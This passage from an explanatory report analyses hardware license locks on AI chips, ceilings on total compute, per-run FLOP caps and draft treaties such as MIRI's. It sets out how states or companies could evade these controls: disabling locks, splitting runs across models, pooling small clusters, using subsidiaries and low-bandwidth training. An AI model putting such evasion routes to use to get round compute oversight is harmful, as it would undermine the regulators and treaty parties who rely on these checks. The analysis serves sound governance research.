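The old stock would shrink only as owners retired their chips, and with rapid growth most of those chips would be fairly new when licensing began. At a nine-month doubling time, half of the old computing power would come from chips sold in the previous nine months. If every chip lasted five years, that half would still be running 51 months after licensing began. Some chips would probably last longer, because prices for five-year-old A100 servers recently tripled. Long rental contracts also keep chips in use, which is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that OpenAI's chips stay in service for several years.

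Licensed hardware would take much longer to become the majority if a stock ceiling counted chips instead of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that about 609,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, came onto the market or into Google's data centers in the last quarter of 2024. They had the computing power of 283,000 H100s. By the third quarter of 2026, quarterly shipments had risen to roughly 800,000 TPUs, equal to 2 million H100s. The number of chips had increased by less than a third, while their computing power had grown sevenfold.

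### Makers outside the scheme

Nvidia alone couldn't bring the licensed share close to 100 percent. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide just over 60 percent of total AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest. Amazon shipped more than 2 million of its Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI counts as equivalent to about 1.3 million H100s. More companies are also introducing their own chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip.

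Licensing would be especially hard to enforce on Google, which Epoch AI found held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Since the TPUs are Google's own, it can't be threatened with the loss of a warranty or future orders. If it also controls the firmware signing keys, it could sign firmware without the lock. A regulator would have to oversee Google's firmware releases directly or require a lock in the chip's circuits. Broadcom's involvement might help with the second option, because one design company could add the same circuit to several customers' chips.

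Huawei is smaller, but an American regulator has little hope of bringing it into a licensing scheme. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei produced about 112,500 Ascend chips per quarter in early 2024, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s. It warns that its ranges for Huawei are very uncertain, and output may have changed a good deal since. A more recent comparison suggests that Huawei is still far behind. Its data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

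If some makers stay out, the licensed share after thirty months with a nine-month doubling time is

licensed share = participating makers' share of new computing power × (1 − 0.099).

Total computing power would grow about tenfold in that time. The table shows what would happen to the unlicensed part.

| Share of new computing power with a lock | Licensed share after 30 months | Unlicensed computing power, compared with the start |
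|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | Unchanged |
| 90% | 81% | 1.9 times as much |
| 60%, roughly Nvidia alone | 54% | 4.6 times as much |

If the scheme covered only Nvidia, licensed chips would just become the majority, but unlicensed computing power would grow to more than four times its level on the day licensing began. The 90 percent row is closer to a scheme that covered every maker outside China. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. Some of that is Nvidia chips, which would have locks under such a scheme, but Chinese makers could expand to replace them.

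## Could licensed chips enforce a limit on each run under a ceiling on total chips?

Licensed chips could enforce a ceiling on total computing power if nearly every chip had a lock and the locks resisted tampering. A per-run cap is harder to enforce because it needs chips that count the computation used for each model, and no known chip does that. The issuer could use one set of license records for both limits but would still need inspectors.

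The example in this section is a world with a million AI chips and a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, the chips perform

1,000,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP a year,

which is enough for 126 runs at the cap. The real stock is more than fifteen times as large, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a real treaty would have to deal with much bigger totals.

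### What each limit does alone

If the ceiling were the only limit, an owner with a tenth of the chips could put about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP into one model in a year and almost 4 × 10^27 in three years.

With a limit on each run but no ceiling on total chips, the number of models could keep growing. If total computing power doubled every nine months, in line with recent sales, 126 runs a year would become nearly 1,300 after thirty months. Developers could use the extra runs to test new training methods and the extra chips to run more copies of each finished model.

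A ceiling also gives other governments more time to respond if the cap fails. An owner of 100,000 chips who escaped the cap would pass 10^26 FLOP in 29 days and 10^27 in 289. With 10,000 chips, reaching 10^27 would take almost eight years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would let owners keep their chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues accept that a country might therefore break out quickly. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties instead dismantled the chips and the supply chain.

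### One set of records for both limits

Each license names one chip and sets how much computation it may do. The issuer's records would therefore show how many licensed chips each owner has and the most computation those chips could have done.

To enforce the ceiling, the issuer would license a new chip only if the total stayed within the limit. The ceiling should count computing power, since new chips are faster than old ones. Scher and colleagues measure it in H100-equivalents, each defined as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. An owner at the limit who bought a chip twice as fast as an H100 would have to retire two H100s. The issuer would need proof that the H100s were gone. The MIRI draft counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

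The issuer could also limit the total computing allowance it grants each year instead of the number of chips. This limit would be quicker to adjust, but it would leave idle chips that an owner could use after breaking the lock.

The issuer could use the same records to identify which owners it had to watch for breaches of the cap. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 7,900 chips a full year. An owner with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years, so the issuer could safely watch that owner less closely. Under a ceiling of a million chips, at most 126 owners could have 7,900 or more, and a regulator could plausibly inspect that many. However, a company could divide 20,000 chips among twenty subsidiaries, so the issuer would have to know who controlled each one.

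License records also leave out any chip that works without a license. The issuer could find those chips only by comparing its records with the manufacturers'. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes production quotas, with makers logging every batch of silicon wafers in a tamper-proof ledger. If chips last five years, a quota of 200,000 a year would hold the example stock at a million. The paper models the quotas on US limits on making controlled drugs and OPEC's limits on oil production. OPEC isn't an encouraging precedent, because its members have often exceeded their quotas.

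### If 1 percent of the chips escape

Suppose 10,000 of the million chips have no working lock. Together they could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, slightly more than the cap, so they could train one forbidden model a year even though they would barely affect the ceiling.

Unlocked chips would make a run over the limit possible only if one group gathered most of them. Aarne and Petrie suggest assigning finished devices to customers at random, so that someone who sabotaged a batch at the factory couldn't arrange to buy it. They also suggest testing about one in every thousand finished devices, which would almost certainly include at least one altered device if there were 10,000 of them. Neither measure would help with chips that owners unlocked after delivery, or with older chips that never had a lock.

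To stay below the cap for five years, a group could have no more than about 1,600 unlocked chips, or 0.16 percent of the example stock. The tolerable percentage would be smaller in a larger stock. One percent of 15 million H100s is 150,000 chips, which could put 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP into one model in a year. Scher and colleagues make the same point against plans that cover only new chips, arguing that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not only on their share of the total.

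### What each kind of lock could enforce

| Lock | What it prevents | What it only delays | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off license | Use of locked chips beyond the ceiling | A run above the cap, once the issuer learns of it | Inspectors who can find out what the chips are training |
| Fixed set | Ordinary training across several sets | Training that needs little communication, or that continues on newer chips | Inspections of cables and network traffic |
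| FLOP counting | Runs above the cap on chips that count | Runs that restart from old checkpoints, if the rules accept data after a waiting period | Auditors for incoming data, and a search for chips that don't count |

With on/off licenses, the issuer has to detect a forbidden run well before it reaches the cap. The 100,000-chip cluster reaches the cap on day 29. If its licenses last seven days and the owner has just renewed them, the issuer must start refusing renewals by about day 22. An inspector who visits once a month could easily discover the run too late.

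A fixed set can act as a rough cap by itself. About 1,600 chips alone would need five years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a developer using ordinary training within one such set would rarely reach that total. The owner of 100,000 chips would have 63 such sets and would try to link them with low-communication training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* considers a version for existing chips, in which data centers would have to use slow cables or keep groups of chips physically apart. Inspectors would have to check the cables, perhaps with cameras. Because of low-communication training, the paper recommends fixed sets only alongside a limit on total computation over time.

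FLOP counting is the only one of these locks that would stop the 100,000-chip run at the cap without anyone detecting it. But it doesn't limit the total number of chips, and an owner with twice as many could train twice as many models. FlexHEG could enforce both limits on one device, using an operating license for the ceiling on total chips and a running total of FLOP for the cap on each run.

### Splitting, pooling and inference

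Suppose the owner of 100,000 chips wants to put 10^27 FLOP into one system and divides the work into ten parts of 10^26. If each part continues training the model from the part before, an on/off license wouldn't detect anything unusual. FLOP counters would block the second part, because the FLOP total stays with the model.

Even with FLOP counters on the chips, a developer could separately train ten specialist models that work together as one system. Only the ceiling on total chips limits such a system, because 100,000 chips can train at most 12 models a year at the per-run limit.

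Small owners could avoid attention by pooling their chips. If eight companies had 2,000 chips each, any one of them would need four years to reach the cap, but together they would reach it in six months. The license records would show eight modest customers. FLOP counters would add up the companies' work as soon as their chips exchanged results, and fixed sets would at least slow communication between one company's chips and another's.

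With on/off licenses, inspectors would have to find out for themselves which chips were connected. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same job. A bandwidth test alone could miss a run like Google's across four regions, which used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The last condition would cover such a run, but to apply it, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing.

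The ceiling matters most for inference, which means running a finished model. After a 29-day run at the cap, the owner of 100,000 chips could use them for inference for the other 336 days of the year, performing about 1.16 × 10^27 FLOP, more than eleven times what the training run used. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state with more chips could use them to run AI research assistants that find better algorithms. Those algorithms would let the state get more out of every permitted run. A per-run cap doesn't restrict any of this, but a ceiling does, and so would smaller allowances. A plain license is therefore about as useful here as a FLOP counter.

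### How actual proposals combine the limits

Of the four proposals below, only MIRI's sets its own figures. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) leaves changes in the limit to an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

| Proposal | Limit on a run | Limit on chips | How the limit on a run could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | No training above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10^22 | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in declared facilities | A technical body acts first; the US and China must agree within 30 days |
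| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Quotes 10^25 FLOP as an example | Production quotas | An expert panel revises it |
| *Keep the Future Human* | An agency agrees it with the member states | Export controls against non-members | The agency raises or lowers it |
| Aarne and Petrie | A cap on total FLOP, without a figure | A cap on all data center computing power | All the approving states sign a new version |

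The MIRI cap is one hundredth of the cap in the example. The owner of 100,000 chips would exceed it in seven hours, and a single seven-day license per chip would cover 24 such runs. On/off licenses could hardly enforce a limit that low. The draft relies on inspectors instead. For every run above 10^22 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the work in writing, and either side could refuse. The developer would have to show the inspectors all its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could still allow larger runs for safe purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

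Scher and colleagues would like tamper-resistant chips to replace some of these inspections later. Using CNAS's estimates, they expect the necessary security to take another two to five years to develop. They know of no significant progress since CNAS published those estimates.

They chose the limit of 16 chips so that small owners could work without supervision but couldn't easily break the rules. They calculate that 16 H100s, doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the useful speed in the example, reaching those totals would take 18 days and five years. Either way, the limit works only if small owners don't pool their chips. A hundred 16-chip clusters working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three weeks.

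The draft's definitions close two loopholes. The draft counts 16-bit equivalents or actual operations, whichever is higher, so developers couldn't get around the cap by switching to simpler arithmetic. It also counts large searches for the best training settings as training if they update a model. The flexHEG log could miss these searches when a person copies the settings into a new run.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* quotes another threshold from existing proposals, 10^20 FLOP per second for a whole cluster. A cluster sustaining this speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours. The speed threshold might identify clusters that need watching, but it couldn't replace a limit on each run.

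Aguirre's plan depends on the hardware regularly sending records of its use to its custodian and the international agency. An offline license, by contrast, only requires the owner to ask for more computation. Reporting would show the agency more of each owner's work, but operators of isolated data centers might refuse it.

Aarne and Petrie's pair of caps is the closest match to the combination in the example. They present it as a way to stop one state from getting too far ahead of the others. They think tracking the chip supply chain would be enough for the cap on total computing power, without flexHEG. They concede that leading states would give up a very large advantage.

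### Would states keep to the limits?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when two rival states would keep such an agreement. They give the value 1 to staying in it, and 0 to losing the race or suffering a catastrophe. A state does better by staying in if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning after cheating first < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and an unrestrained race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a state should cheat only if doing so gives it more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent, so the result depends heavily on the value of winning, which nobody can measure. The model also treats defeat by a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe, which probably makes the agreement look more stable than it would be.

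A ceiling on total chips could limit how much a state gains by cheating. Suppose two states have 500,000 chips each and one secretly disables its locks. In a year it could train a model with 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 63 times the cap, while its rival's chips were still limited to the cap. With 50,000 chips each, the cheater could reach only about six times the cap.

### Why a fixed cap loses force

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, after three years, a run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model that would originally have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

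The table shows how far the cap would have to fall to hold capability level.

| Years after the start | Cap in FLOP | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Runs a year with a million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 7,900 | 126 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2,600 | 380 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 880 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 290 | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 98 | 10,000 |

The estimate is an average of past progress, and the future rate could be quite different. The cap would have to fall to a tenth of its original level in 3.3 years if progress were a factor of two a year, and in 1.4 years if it were a factor of five. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. A panel that met once a year could be slow to react to another such advance.

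A falling cap makes hidden chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. In the example, the number of chips needed for a forbidden run would fall within four years from a level agencies could probably find to one they would find quite difficult to detect.

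For this reason they would also restrict research into better AI algorithms, although they normally consider such restrictions a bad idea. A chip lock can do little to enforce these restrictions, because researchers can test many ideas in small runs or work them out on paper. The draft would instead rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried about efficiency gains. They point out that better algorithms also improve the largest models, so the developers with the most computing power should stay ahead and could use their lead to develop defenses. This argument is reasonable for rules that follow the frontier but much weaker for a fixed cap, which stops the best-equipped developers from training larger models while everyone else catches up.

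### Lowering the cap on chips already sold

Regulators would need a way to decide how far to lower the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests testing models on a broad set of tasks and lowering the cap when a model matches earlier results with less computation. It also proposes a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

The changes needed would then depend on the lock. An on/off license contains no cap, so the chips could stay as they are, but the licenses might have to be shorter. If the cap fell to 10^25 FLOP, the 100,000-chip cluster could reach it in under three days, so a seven-day license would be too long. Existing chips with only 100 spare fuses couldn't accept new licenses that often for five years.

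Fixed sets would have to shrink from about 1,600 chips to 160. Each chip would need a new list of partners and a way to reject the old one. A set of 160 is only slightly larger than the group of 144 that DeepSeek uses to generate answers. Another tenfold cut would reduce the sets to 16 chips, too few for that kind of service.

If chips count FLOP, lowering the cap means changing one number in the rules, but any state whose approval is required could refuse to sign the change, and the old cap could then stay in force while algorithms improved. Negotiators could instead write a yearly reduction into the original rules, so that the cap would fall unless states agreed to stop it. They would have to commit to that reduction without knowing how fast algorithms would improve, and the chips would need clocks that owners couldn't set back.

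Aarne and Petrie also discuss a "ratchet", under which chips accept new rules only if they are more permissive. This would make it impossible to lower the limit, so the initial limit would have to be very strict, with exceptions added later for work that proved safe. They acknowledge that even then, better algorithms could eventually make runs below the limit dangerous.

A lower cap can't undo training that has already happened. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which have weights that anyone can download. Their treaty would let people keep using these models but ban further training above 10^23 FLOP. FLOP counters could enforce that ban only on chips that have them. For older chips, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, after which owners might return some of the chips for refitting.
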